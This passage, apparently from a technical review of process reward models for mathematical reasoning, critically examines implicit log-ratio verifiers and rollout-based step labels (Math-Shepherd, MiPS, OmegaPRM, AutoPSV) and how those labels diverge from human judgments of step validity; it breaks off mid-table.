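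So the identity ties a step score only to the verifier's own solution scores, and any link to correctness has to come from training. Yuan and colleagues also describe Q(t) as an exact expectation of the outcome reward, but it is an exponential average, which gives extra weight to high-scoring endings and equals the ordinary expectation only when all the endings score the same. With β at 0.05, an ending that scores 0.5 higher gets about 22,000 times the weight of another with the same reference probability.

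They use the second proposition to argue that their scores may be more accurate than rollout labels. They argue that hard estimation overstates a step's value, while soft estimation understates it on difficult problems because the solver rarely reaches the right answer. A score between the two could reduce both errors.

This argument has two problems. First, the proposition takes the mean and maximum over the verifier's own solution scores, while *Math-Shepherd* compares each sampled answer with the known correct one, so the proposition doesn't show that Q(t) lies between the labels that rollouts produce. Second, a score that lies between two estimates isn't necessarily better than either. Suppose the true success probability of a prefix is 0.2 and two of eight rollouts succeed. The soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1, so a score of 0.9 lies between them but is far worse than the soft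 label. The claim that soft estimation understates the value also depends on the target. The soft label is an unbiased estimate of the success probability for the solver that wrote the rollouts, and it is too low only if the target is a stronger solver's success probability or the validity of the step.

If the two models stay fixed, changing β multiplies every score by the same factor. At β = 0.05, the example's mean, prefix score and maximum become 0.009, 0.020 and 0.044, and the prefix score keeps its relative position between the other two. Yuan and colleagues state that the prefix score approaches the mean as β grows without limit and the maximum as β shrinks to zero. These limits assume that the solution scores stay the same while β changes, but the trained model's probabilities would then no longer add up to 1. Suppose the example has just one other solution, with a probability of 0.6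 under the reference model and 0.4 under the trained one. Keeping all three solution scores and setting β to 2 would require trained probabilities that add up to 0.95.

### The earlier token-level result

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, had already argued that such a ratio contains information about individual tokens. They studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other. DPO uses the log-ratio score S and increases the gap between S for the preferred response and S for the rejected one. Its original derivation treats a whole response as a single action. Rafailov and colleagues redid it token by token and found that, at the optimum,

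β ln [P(token | prefix) / R(token | prefix)] = r + U(prefix plus token) − U(prefix).

Here r is the reward for the token, and U(prefix) is the total reward that the best possible solver could still expect from that prefix, minus a penalty for departing from the reference model. If the only reward comes with the final answer, r is zero for every earlier token, and the score of a step is the change in U. This change is a kind of advantage, but it is defined for a solver that has already adapted to the reward, whereas V(t) is the success probability of the current solver.

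They also prove that every token-level reward has a log-ratio counterpart that predicts the same preferences between whole responses. Preference data therefore can't show whether the reward arrives entirely at the last token or is spread across the steps. The log-ratio formula divides the total in one particular way, without any evidence about the steps. Rafailov and colleagues note that any language model is optimal for some token-level reward, though the reward may not be well-behaved. This generality weakens the first proposition as evidence.

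Rafailov and colleagues support their claim that DPO assigns credit to the right tokens with a handful of examples. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts, then altered a correct summary of a post about a job interview, changing an offer of $38,000 to $250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. In the trained model's log-ratio scores, the two errors stood out, while the scores of the other words stayed about the same. They call this evidence qualitative and ask for a larger study. The errors were also blatant, and a contradiction between a summary and its source is easier to detect than a wrong step in algebra.

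Another of their results affects where to put the threshold between good and bad steps. Averaged over text that the reference model writes, the log-ratio is zero where the two models agree and negative where they differ. In the worked example, the last step averages −0.22 over the two endings. A step score slightly below zero is therefore not by itself a sign of a mistake. The effect accumulates over tokens, so longer steps written by the reference model tend to score lower.

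### What perfect training would give

The propositions don't establish how outcome labels affect the step scores. The cross-entropy loss allows a more direct answer, which Yuan and colleagues don't derive. Suppose the reference model writes the training solutions and P minimises the loss over every solution that model could write, not just a sample.

Moving probability from wrong solutions to right ones always lowers this loss, so P ends up giving wrong solutions no probability at all. Among the right solutions, the loss is lowest when P/R is the same for all of them, because each further increase in the ratio reduces the loss by less. P is then the reference model restricted to its correct solutions, with P(y) = R(y)/V(0) for each of them. Adding up all the correct solutions that pass through a given prefix gives P(prefix) = R(prefix) × V(t)/V(0), so that

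Q(t) = β ln [V(t)/V(0)],

and the score of step t is β ln [V(t)/V(t−1)]. This is the advantage on a logarithmic scale, with the reference model as the solver.

If the rollout fractions in the pen problem were the exact success probabilities and V(0) were 0.75, the four steps would score 0, +0.15, −0.85 and +0.85 at β = 1. The last line, which subtracts the voucher, would add 0.13. The arithmetic slip would stand out, and the repair would get full credit. An ideal verifier of this kind would also handle the tan 100° problem better than an exact estimate of V does, because the valid opening steps barely change the solver's tiny chance of success and so would score close to 0.

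P is itself a language model that can solve problems, so we can test whether it reaches this ideal. If it did, it would never write a wrong solution to a problem that the reference model can solve. Yuan and colleagues ran their trained models as solvers on MATH. The reference model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, got 45.2% right. The model trained with cross-entropy got 28.6%, and the one trained with DPO, whose loss is also lowest when wrong solutions have zero probability, got 25.8%. The trained models were therefore far from the ideal, at least on new problems, so we can't assume that their step scores equal the logarithm of a ratio of success probabilities.

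Part of the reason is probably the small β. For σ(S) to reach 0.9 at β = 0.05, the trained model has to give a solution e⁴⁴ times the probability that the reference model gives it. This is possible for one particular long solution, whose probability is tiny to begin with, but not for right solutions in general, because their average ratio is at most 1/V(0), which is 2 on a problem that the reference model solves half the time. Training can reduce the loss by memorising the sampled right solutions and by making the wrong ones much less likely, which moves probability to other text. Rafailov and colleagues note that DPO can lower the likelihood of all its training data in favour of "extrapolated responses" when the reference model was first fine-tuned on the preferred responses. A prefix score averages over every possible continuation, so unlabelled text can affect it.

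The number of training solutions is another limit. In the worked example, P could instead give the prefix a probability of 0.48 and ending A a probability of 1. Solution A would still score 0.88, but the prefix would score 0.18 instead of 0.41, and the last step 0.69 instead of 0.47. Training on A without B couldn't distinguish the two versions of P. With B included, the scores of both solutions would determine the prefix score. A real problem has an enormous number of possible solutions, and Yuan and colleagues sampled eight.

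Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, call the step scores "weakly identified", since many ways of dividing the total among tokens satisfy the same outcome labels. They suspect the scores may pick up formatting habits that happen to correlate with success. Because the labels don't determine the split, it depends on how the network generalises from one solution to another, much as it does for an every-token verifier, whose prefixes also rarely repeat.

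### Results on MATH

Yuan and colleagues trained on about 33,000 mathematics problems, with eight solutions to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tried four losses. DPO and NCA (noise contrastive alignment) need pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. KTO (a method based on prospect theory) and cross-entropy use single labelled solutions, and don't need equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.

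They tested each verifier by best-of-N on 500 MATH problems, scoring each solution by its lowest step score. Three solvers of different strength wrote the candidates. The table gives the average accuracy over N = 4, 16 and 64 for each solver, except in the first row, which gives single-sample accuracy.

| Verifier | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
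| Untrained reference model | 16.5 | 50.5 | 70.5 | 45.8 |
| Rollout-trained PRM | 22.9 | 51.4 | 68.9 | 47.8 |
| Log-ratio, KTO | 17.5 | 50.7 | 68.9 | 45.7 |
| Log-ratio, cross-entropy | 23.6 | 53.3 | 68.3 | 48.4 |
| Log-ratio, NCA | 23.5 | 53.7 | 71.2 | 49.4 |
| Log-ratio, DPO | 23.9 | 55.5 | 71.7 | 50.4 |

The rollout-trained PRM is Yuan and colleagues' reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd* on the same problems and solutions. The DPO version beat it by 2.6 points, or about 13 of the 500 problems, and the cross-entropy version beat it by 0.6 points, or three problems. Two openly released PRMs, trained on other data, averaged 49.1, so only the DPO and NCA versions did better than every existing verifier in the comparison. The KTO version did no better than the untrained model. On their own, the KTO and cross-entropy versions didn't beat plain majority voting, but they did when Yuan and colleagues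 used their scores to weight the votes.

The second row matters most for interpreting the step scores. The reference model scored each step by the probability it assigned to the text. Each solution's score was its lowest step score, and the highest-scoring solution was selected. The model had never trained on these outcome labels, although Meta had already trained it on human preferences. This method raised the average from 39.1% to 45.8%, about three-fifths of the best log-ratio verifier's improvement. With the 70B solver, it beat the rollout-trained PRM and came within 1.2 points of the DPO version. A scorer that measures only how plausible the text looks can therefore produce a best-of-N gain of this size.

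Yuan and colleagues also tried the DPO version with no reference model in training or scoring. It averaged 50.3%, almost exactly what it got with one. They argue that the propositions still apply, because leaving out the reference model is the same as using one that gives every token equal probability, and the constant cancels when comparing solutions. But the constant applies to each token, so it adds up to more for a longer step and cancels only between texts of equal length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it is 11.5 per token before multiplying by β.

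Their other explanation is more plausible. A sound step to which both models assign high probability gets a ratio near 1 and so a score near 0, and dividing by the reference model's probability can hide that the step is good. This is reasonable for an estimate of advantage, since a routine step hardly changes the chance of success, but it is unhelpful for choosing the best solution. The two propositions describe the log-ratio, but the best-of-N results hardly depend on it.

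### Cost and extra step labels

The method's clearest advantage is that it takes less computation to develop. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step takes 80 extra continuations. Yuan and colleagues found that the rollout method used 38.8 times as many arithmetic operations as the cross-entropy version, counting both data collection and training. Their abstract describes this as needing less than 1/38 of the training data, but they measured operations. Scoring a solution, however, takes two models instead of one, which raised the total GPU time for best-of-N by half with the Mistral solver and by a tenth with the 70B solver.

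Because the labels are easy to obtain, it is also practical to retrain the verifier as the solver changes. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) uses log-ratio scores in reinforcement learning for this reason. More data helped, and adding solutions per problem seemed to help more than adding problems. The cross-entropy version improved on a single sample even when trained on only one solution per problem.

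Yuan and colleagues then tested whether step labels would improve accuracy. They trained the DPO version further on the rollout labels from their reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd*, aiming to raise the scores of positive steps and lower those of negative ones. Its average accuracy went from 50.4% to 50.1%. They caution against concluding that step labels are useless, because rollout labels are noisy and their training method may not have been the best one. Also, the loss they print contains the absolute value of the step score, so a positive label on a step with a negative score would push the score further down. This may be only a mistake in the formula, but if the code does the same, the experiment didn't test what it was meant to.

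The extra labels came from rollouts rather than people, and Yuan and colleagues don't report comparing their step scores with human step labels. In the introduction to their ICML 2025 version, they also give best-of-N on MATH as the evaluation and don't mention human labels. Gao and colleagues did compare step scores with human labels, using ProcessBench. The log-ratio verifier did worse there than one trained on every prefix, by a wide margin with a small model and a narrower one with a larger model.

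## How do sampled continuations turn final answers into step labels?

In the log-ratio method, the link between a step's score and its correctness depends on how training generalises. Rollouts provide a more direct link because their success count estimates V(t). A PRM then learns to predict labels based on that count.

### The Math-Shepherd procedure

Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Their *Math-Shepherd* pipeline has five stages:

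1. Train solvers with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the GSM8K and MATH training problems, sample 15 solutions per problem from each, and remove duplicates.
2. Cut every solution after each of its steps.
3. From each cut, have another model (the "completer") write N = 8 continuations, each ending in an answer.
4. Compare the answers with the known one and turn the number of successes into a hard or soft label.
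5. Train a PRM to predict the label after each step, using cross-entropy.

This method produced about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. Wang and colleagues trained on the hard labels for convenience, because two ordinary tokens can represent "has potential" and "no potential" without adding an output to the model.

When choosing the best of 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, the PRM beat an outcome-trained verifier by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points with three solvers. On GSM8K, the gain was 0.7 to 1.4 points. On MATH, the PRM also beat one trained on PRM800K's human labels, but this is weak evidence about which labels were better. Wang and colleagues point out that their dataset was four times larger, and that the PRM800K annotators labeled solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the Llama models in the test.

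They also checked the labels by annotating 160 steps from the GSM8K training set by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time at N = 4. Accuracy then fell as N grew, which they attribute to false positives. Soft labels kept moving closer to the human labels.

The 86% has a standard error of almost three points, and it was measured with a completer ten times the size of the one that labelled the dataset. The larger completer had also trained on the problems it was finishing. When Wang and colleagues removed the questions behind the 160 steps from its training data, its labels moved markedly further from the human ones. They conclude that a completer should learn the questions in advance. That is practical advice for labelling a training set, but the result suggests that the 86% probably overstates how well the method would do on unfamiliar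 problems.

### What more samples can and cannot fix

Let p be the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from a given prefix. If the N continuations are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

P(hard label = 1) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

In an invented example, one prefix is sound but leads into a difficult problem, with p = 0.1. Another contains a mistake that the completer sometimes corrects, with p = 0.3.

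| Chance of a hard label of 1 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound but difficult, p = 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 81% | 97% |
| Flawed but repairable, p = 0.3 | 76% | 94% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

With eight samples, hard estimation labels the sound prefix wrong 43% of the time and the flawed one right 94% of the time. Increasing N to 32 nearly eliminates the first error and makes the second almost certain. A sampled language model can in principle write any text, so p is never exactly zero, and with enough rollouts every prefix would get a hard label of 1. This is consistent with the drop in accuracy that Wang and colleagues saw beyond N = 4.

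As N grows, soft labels settle at 0.1 for the sound prefix and 0.3 for the flawed one instead of drifting towards 1, so the flawed prefix gets the higher label. The flawed prefix has more successful continuations than the sound one about 76% of the time at N = 8 and about 97% of the time at N = 32. Extra samples reduce the noise in the estimate of V(t), but V(t) itself ranks these prefixes the opposite way from a human annotator.

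A stronger completer makes the sound prefix less likely to be mislabelled. If it raises p from 0.1 to 0.6, the chance of a wrong hard label at N = 8 falls from 43% to less than 0.1%. But a stronger completer is usually also better at repairing mistakes. If it raises p to 0.6 for the flawed prefix too, the two prefixes have identical label distributions and can't be told apart, however many rollouts are sampled. In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) give an example of a completer that continues from an obvious mistake in step 6 and still gets the right answer. On Wang and colleagues' 160 steps, larger completers gave labels closer to the human ones, so the benefit seems to have outweighed the harm on grade-school problems.

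Since easy problems need fewer samples than hard ones, some later methods adjust N to the problem. Sun and colleagues start with 16 continuations from the problem statement alone and add more until over ten succeed, which takes about 110 when the solver's success rate is 10%. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses a search that starts with 6 continuations and allows up to 32. These schedules estimate V(t) more efficiently but do not reduce the repair problem.

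### Soft labels, hard labels and the values in between

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, developed nearly the same procedure independently of *Math-Shepherd* and called it MiPS, for model-induced process supervision. MiPS trains the verifier to predict the fraction K/N itself, with no cut-off between good and bad steps. It uses 32 continuations per step on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, and 8 on MATH.

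Like Yuan and colleagues, they argue that soft labels understate the quality of a step and hard labels overstate it. If so, using the minimum step score as the solution score is risky with soft labels, because low scores are often too low, and using the maximum is risky with hard labels, because high scores are often too high. They tested all four combinations on GSM8K with three 7-billion-parameter models, and for each model soft labels worked better with the maximum and hard labels with the minimum. With the strongest model, accuracy was 80.3% for soft labels with the maximum, 79.2% for hard labels with the minimum, and 77.8% and 78.1% for the other two combinations.

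The maximum is an odd way to combine step scores when checking steps, since one high score can hide a mistake in any other step. It works partly because early steps get low scores, so the maximum mostly reflects the later ones. In the MiPS experiments, including the first steps when averaging scores instead also often made selection worse. At the end of a solution, V(t) is the outcome label, so a verifier used this way is largely judging whether the answer is right. It still beat a verifier trained only on complete solutions, by 0.7 points on GSM8K and 4.2 on MATH. On MATH, however, it did worse than majority voting, which the MiPS paper attributes to using a verifier smaller than the solver.

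It is unsettled whether soft labels train a better PRM than hard labels. Wang and colleagues saw no substantial difference in *Math-Shepherd*. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues found that PRMs classified steps in solutions to MATH test problems with 70.1% accuracy when trained on soft labels and 63.3% when trained on hard ones. They describe this small test set as a process supervision set and don't mention human labelling, so its labels may also come from rollouts. If so, the comparison only shows that training on soft labels makes a PRM better at predicting other rollout labels.

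A third option is a label between the two. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, start from a common objective in reinforcement learning, which rewards a solver for correct answers and penalises it for moving away from its initial version. The prefix value that follows from this objective is

label = (1/η) ln E[exp(η r)],

where r is 1 for a continuation with the right answer and 0 otherwise, E averages over the initial solver's continuations, and η controls how much weight the successes get. For a success rate p, this simplifies to (1/η) ln(1 − p + p e^η). It approaches the soft label as η shrinks to zero and the hard label as η grows. They sampled 16 continuations per step and used η = 2 for data from one solver and η = 10 for data from another.

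| Successes out of 16 | Soft label | η = 2 | η = 10 | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues' formula is the same exponential average that gives a log-ratio verifier its prefix scores, with β = 1/η, but they average over real outcomes, while the log-ratio identity averages over the verifier's own scores. Their labels therefore lie between the soft and hard labels computed from the same rollouts.

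At η = 10, one lucky continuation moves the label from 0 to 0.72, so the label keeps most of the sampling noise of hard estimation. The formula also can't correct a wrong ordering, because its output always rises with p. Zhang and colleagues report best-of-N gains over existing PRMs of 1% on GSM8K and 2–3% on MATH. They rate each solution by its lowest step score. The MiPS results suggest that this rule suits labels near the hard end, which may account for some of the gain.

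### Searching for the first error

Labelling every step separately takes a lot of computation. Luo and colleagues' OmegaPRM looks only for the first error, since Lightman and colleagues had found that labels up to that point are enough to train a PRM. It takes a solution with a wrong answer, cuts it in the middle and samples eight continuations from there. If any continuation reaches the correct answer, OmegaPRM treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If none does, it searches the first half. A solution in 16 pieces takes four checks instead of 16, so 32 continuations instead of 128.

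The search relies on the hard label at each cut being correct, and Luo and colleagues state that they assume no false positives or negatives. A wrong label does more damage here than in step-by-step labelling. If the mistake is in piece 3 and the solver can repair it with p = 0.3, the check after piece 8 passes 94% of the time, and the search then marks pieces 3 to 8 as correct and places the mistake later. If the mistake is instead in the last piece of a difficult solution, with p = 0.1 at every earlier cut, the search has to pass four checks to find it. Each has a 57% chance of passing, so the search succeeds only about 11% of the time.

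To limit these errors, they sampled 32 solutions to each training problem and dropped the problems that the solver always or never got right. This filter does little for the case above. A problem that the solver gets right 10% of the time has a 97% chance of passing the filter, but eight rollouts from a sound prefix with p = 0.1 will all reach a wrong answer 43% of the time.

OmegaPRM also keeps its rollouts in a tree and starts new searches from them. It favours short continuations that went wrong after a prefix with a high success rate, because they contain mistakes that the solver should have avoided. With the same computation, step-by-step labelling produced 200,000 examples and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, of which Luo and colleagues used 1.5 million. Halving the search interval reduces computation only about fourfold for a solution split into 16 pieces, so most of the 75-fold difference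 must come from reusing rollouts.

According to the OmegaPRM paper's abstract, the method raised Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%. Majority voting over 64 samples reached 67.2% without a PRM, so the PRM added 2.2 points, or 11 problems. A PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels reached 67.6%. *MM-PRM* (2025), a study of PRMs for mathematics problems with images, nevertheless describes tree search as the most effective labelling strategy.

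Sun and colleagues keep the binary search but replace the rule that one success is enough. They divide the success rate after a prefix by the success rate on the bare problem, V(0), and call the prefix correct if the ratio is above 0.5. On the hard problem in the example, V(0) and p are both about 0.1, so the ratio is about 1 and the sound prefix passes. If the flawed prefix with p = 0.3 belongs to a problem that the solver gets right 90% of the time, the ratio is 0.33 and the prefix fails. An ideally trained log-ratio verifier would output the logarithm of this same ratio, V(t)/V(0).

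To choose the threshold, they compared the ratio with human labels on 1,000 steps from PRM800K. Some steps that annotators had marked wrong still had successful rollouts. The share of correct steps grew as the ratio rose, and they report that almost any threshold between 0 and 1 would have separated correct from incorrect steps better than the one-success rule. This is evidence that hard estimation discards information contained in the rollouts.

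Sun and colleagues also weight each continuation by the logarithm of its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely its tokens were, to correct for chance in the counts. This second change is harder to justify because it gives extra weight to unlikely continuations and so introduces a bias. The plain fraction K/N is unbiased because likely continuations already turn up more often in the sample.

### Labels from an outcome-trained verifier

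An outcome-trained verifier that scores every step already estimates V(t), so it can replace the rollouts. *AutoPSV* (Lu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) trains such a verifier on final answers with squared error, much as Cobbe and colleagues did. It then computes the relative change in the verifier's score f at each step, [f(t) − f(t−1)] / f(t−1). The first step where the score falls by half or more counts as the first error. That step and all later steps get a label of 0, and all earlier steps get a 1.

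If the verifier's scores in the pen problem equalled the rollout fractions, the drop from 0.875 to 0.375 at the arithmetic slip would be 57%. AutoPSV would then mark steps 3 and 4 as wrong, as the first-major-mistake rule does. Measuring the relative drop also suits hard problems, where V(t) is low from the start. But AutoPSV's rule misses gradual declines. If scores run 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, no single step halves the score, though the solution's chance of success falls by three-quarters overall.

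AutoPSV processed about 127 tokens to label a GSM8K solution, compared with 2,808 for rollouts. On MATH, the counts were 273 and 21,626. Once the outcome verifier is trained, AutoPSV also needs no known answers. Lu and colleagues used it to label 7,000 model-written problems that had no reference solutions, and adding them to the training data improved selection among five GSM8K candidates by 1.6 to 2.1 points.

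The error-detection test used steps where the two sides of an equation didn't match. At a threshold of 0.5, precision was 0.85 and recall was 0.90. A program found these errors, so no human judgment was involved. Mismatched arithmetic is probably the easiest kind of mistake to detect. The result supports using the score drop to catch arithmetic slips, but it doesn't show that the drop would catch a bad plan or a missing justification.

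The labels also can't contain more information about correctness than the verifier that produced them. A new verifier trained only on AutoPSV labels did slightly worse than the original outcome verifier on GSM8K (for instance, 71.4% against 74.1% with one solver). The original verifier improved by 0.2 to 1.1 points when Lu and colleagues continued training it on those labels. Verifiers trained on AutoPSV labels performed about as well as those trained on rollout labels, so AutoPSV labels, which take less compute, seem good enough for choosing among solutions.

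### Reading reliability from the success count

Hard estimation gives the same label to a step with one successful continuation and a step with sixteen. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (February 2026) uses the number of successes, which hard estimation discards, to judge how far to trust each label. Li, Huang and colleagues worked with a dataset of 565,096 solutions to problems with images, labeled by hard estimation with 16 continuations per step. Only 3.57% of the steps have a label of 0. Steps with very few successes still count as correct, and Li and colleagues treat their labels as "pseudo-positive" because the solver probably recovered from a mistake by luck or self-correction.

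Li and colleagues compared three subsets, each a quarter of the data. One was random, one contained the solutions with the lowest average success rates, and one favoured solutions with both good and bad steps. The mixed subset trained the PRM with the highest F1 on a test set with human step labels, followed by the low-success subset and then the random one. The mixed and low-success subsets had similar shares of bad steps (11.0% and 12.6%), but the average success rate per step was 0.72 in the mixed subset and 0.60 in the low-success subset. Li and colleagues conclude that a training set needs both errors and positive labels based on many successes.

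Their analysis treats an unreliable label as a correct one flipped with probability ε. Let q be the true probability that the step is correct. The average squared size of the training gradient is then proportional to

(1 − 4ε) q(1 − q) + ε.

The term q(1 − q) is largest for the steps that an ideal model would find most uncertain, which are the most informative. Noise shrinks this term, and at ε = 0.25 it disappears. The gradient is then equally large for clear and unclear steps, so its size no longer indicates which steps are informative. Real label errors depend on the step and the solver rather than being random flips, and Li and colleagues call the constant rate an approximation.

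They gave each solution a single score that combined its mixture of labels with the average success rate of its positive steps. Training on the best-scoring 10% of solutions matched training on all of them and saved 95.5% of the computation. This shows that the counts help to select useful training data, but it is only indirect evidence that low-count positives are wrong, because the subsets also differ in other ways, such as problem difficulty.

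A low count is stronger evidence of a flawed step on an easy problem than on a hard one. In the dataset, the average success rate is 0.86, so a step with one success in 16 stands out. Suppose continuations on an easy problem succeed 80% of the time from sound prefixes and 10% from flawed ones. One success in 16 is then almost impossible from a sound prefix, so the step is very probably flawed. On a hard problem, the rates might be 10% and 2%. One success in 16 then has a probability of 33% from the sound prefix and 24% from the flawed one, so the count barely distinguishes them. Discarding all low-count positives would remove many sound steps from hard problems. Comparing the count with the success rate on the bare problem, as Sun and colleagues do, shows whether the problem is easy or hard, but telling the two hard prefixes apart takes more rollouts. With 64, the sound one would average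 about six successes and the flawed one about one.

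## When do answer-derived step scores and human judgments disagree?

Rollout labels estimate a solver's chance of success, while human annotators judge whether steps are valid. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues used hard estimation with seven solvers from the Qwen2.5 family to label steps from the PRM800K test set. These labels matched the human labels between 61% and 67% of the time.

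| Solver | Accuracy | F1 | Wrong steps labelled wrong, per 100 steps | Correct steps labelled correct, per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1.5B, base | 65.5% | 0.698 | 40 | 26 |
| Maths 1.5B, instruct | 66.5% | 0.650 | 31 | 35 |
| Maths 7B, base | 64.6% | 0.674 | 37 | 28 |
| Maths 7B, instruct | 66.5% | 0.671 | 34 | 32 |
| General 7B, instruct | 61.0% | 0.521 | 21 | 40 |
| General 14B, instruct | 61.0% | 0.551 | 24 | 37 |
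| General 32B, instruct | 63.1% | 0.549 | 22 | 41 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. If a is the accuracy and c is the share of all steps that are wrong and labelled wrong, then F1 = 2c / (2c + 1 − a). This gives c, and a − c is the share of steps that are correct and labelled correct. The calculation assumes that F1 measures how well the labels find wrong steps. Xie and colleagues don't state this, but their results with a filter, described below, make sense only if it is true.

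The smallest solver had the highest F1, and going from 7 to 32 billion parameters among the general-purpose models raised accuracy by only two points. Xie and colleagues also report a large mismatch at every number of rollouts they tried.

The solvers have similar accuracy but make different mistakes. These results and the filtered ones are all possible only if between 45% and 59% of the steps are wrong. The three general-purpose solvers therefore missed roughly half or more of the wrong steps but labelled most of the correct steps correctly. The 1.5B base model found at least two-thirds of the wrong steps and rejected at least a third of the correct ones. F1 is also a poor guide here, since labelling every step as wrong would score between 0.62 and 0.75.

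### Errors that the solver repairs

One of Xie and colleagues' examples asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution divides by 3 and then by 7 to get 481, which it wrongly treats as prime (481 = 13 × 37). A solver continuing from here only has to factor 481 correctly to reach the right answer, 3 + 37 = 40. A PRM trained on unfiltered rollout labels gave the false step a score of 0.89.

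Rollout labels often place an error too late because a mistake becomes harder to repair as more of the solution depends on it. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout labels with the human-labeled error positions in ProcessBench. It ran eight rollouts per step with each of four solvers and took the first step with no successful rollout as the predicted error. On problems that the solver usually gets right, the prediction was often close to the true position but tended to come after it.

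Suppose a solution goes wrong at step 3 and the numbers of successful rollouts after its five steps are 7, 7, 3, 1 and 0. Hard estimation places the error at step 5, two steps late, because some rollouts still succeed after steps 3 and 4. The success count does fall at step 3, from 7 to 3, but hard labels don't record that drop.

A better solver can make this problem worse. Ding and colleagues found that the late predictions for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were mostly on problems where the model does well, which they attribute to its ability to correct errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, the weaker model, the late predictions were spread more evenly across easy and hard problems.

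### Valid steps that the solver can't finish from

*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on final answers and tested it on the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. One problem asks how many divisors of 17017¹⁷ leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 12. The model got the right answer in 74 of 4,096 attempts, or 1.8%.

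A solution in Deng begins by factorising 17017 as 7 × 11 × 13 × 17, which is correct and useful. If the model then has about a 1.8% chance of success, there is an 86% chance that eight rollouts from that point all fail, which would give the correct factorisation a hard label of 0.

Ding and colleagues found the same pattern in ProcessBench, where predictions that came too early were mostly on problems the solver rarely gets right. Sun and colleagues examined 1,000 PRM800K steps and found that some steps people had marked correct seemed to slightly lower the chance of success. They suggest this is because the reasoning was unconventional. A solver that has mostly seen one method may do worse after a correct first step in another.

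A low score on a valid step may be an error by the PRM rather than this kind of disagreement. Xie and colleagues show a solution that subtracts 212 from 2121 in base 3 by converting both numbers to base 10. Their PRM trained on raw rollout labels gave the second conversion, 212₃ = 23, a score of only 0.40, which they attribute to the limitations of the solver that wrote the rollouts. But the solver only has to subtract 23 from 70 and convert the result back, which even a weak solver should manage. V should therefore be high there, so the low score is more likely an error by the PRM.

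### Steps after the first error

The solution about 10101 goes on to name 3 as the smallest prime factor and 481 as the largest, then correctly adds them to get 484. Both steps follow from the false claim. Under Uesato and colleagues' rule, both would be incorrect, while PRM800K's annotators would have stopped before reaching them. Someone who judged each line on its own could accept the addition.

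The success probability V, by contrast, can stay high after the false claim, since the solver can still go back. It falls as the solver commits to 481 and is 0 once the final answer is written. The PRM trained on raw labels gave the last three lines 0.87, 0.62 and 0.59. The first two could be reasonable estimates of V for a solver that often catches such mistakes, but 0.59 for a finished solution with the wrong answer is an error under any standard.

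Xie and colleagues' standard for these steps isn't entirely consistent. Their filter is prompted to accept a step if it is sound given the earlier ones, which is close to validity of the individual step, z(t). But they also count it as a success that their final PRM gives low scores to every line after the false claim, which is closer to soundness of the prefix, Z(t).

### Valid steps that make no progress

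In the base-3 example, the solution opens with a statement that it will "follow these steps". All three of Xie and colleagues' PRMs scored this sentence at about 0.9. A PRM that judges validity should accept it, because it contains no mathematics that could be wrong.

*Rewarding Progress* gives the similar example of a solver restating the question. This shouldn't change the chance of success much, so the step's advantage is about zero. But its soft label is about 0.9 on a problem the solver gets right 90% of the time and about 0.2 on one it gets right 20% of the time. Annotators following PRM800K's instructions would label the restatement neutral, because a positive step has to make progress.

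### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Another AIME problem in Deng's paper is to find the number of triples (a, b, c), with each number at most 729, for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 2187. The correct answer is the last three digits of that count, 735. One solution assumes that x³ and x always leave the same remainder when divided by 27, which fails at x = 2, since 2³ = 8. Later, it multiplies 27 by 545 and gets 14,735. The correct product is 14,715, so without the second mistake its final answer would have been 715. Copying the outcome label onto the steps marks both mistaken steps as correct.

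The model reached 735 in 6 of 4,096 attempts. Guessing at random among the thousand possible answers would succeed about four times, so the result is roughly what chance would produce.

How often this happens depends on two quantities. Let s be the probability that the solver reasons soundly to the right answer, and g the probability that it reaches the right answer when its reasoning is flawed. The share of right answers that rest on flawed reasoning is then

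(1 − s)g / [s + (1 − s)g].

A strong solver on open-ended problems might have s = 0.8 and g = 0.02, in which case 0.5% of correct answers come from flawed reasoning. When there are only two possible answers, g is about 0.5, and with s = 0.5 the share is 33%. For a problem far beyond the solver, with s = 0.0001 and g = 0.001, it is 91%. Most correct answers can therefore come from flawed reasoning even when lucky answers are rare, if sound solutions are even rarer.

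The published rates vary about as much:

| Task | Model | Right outcomes with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
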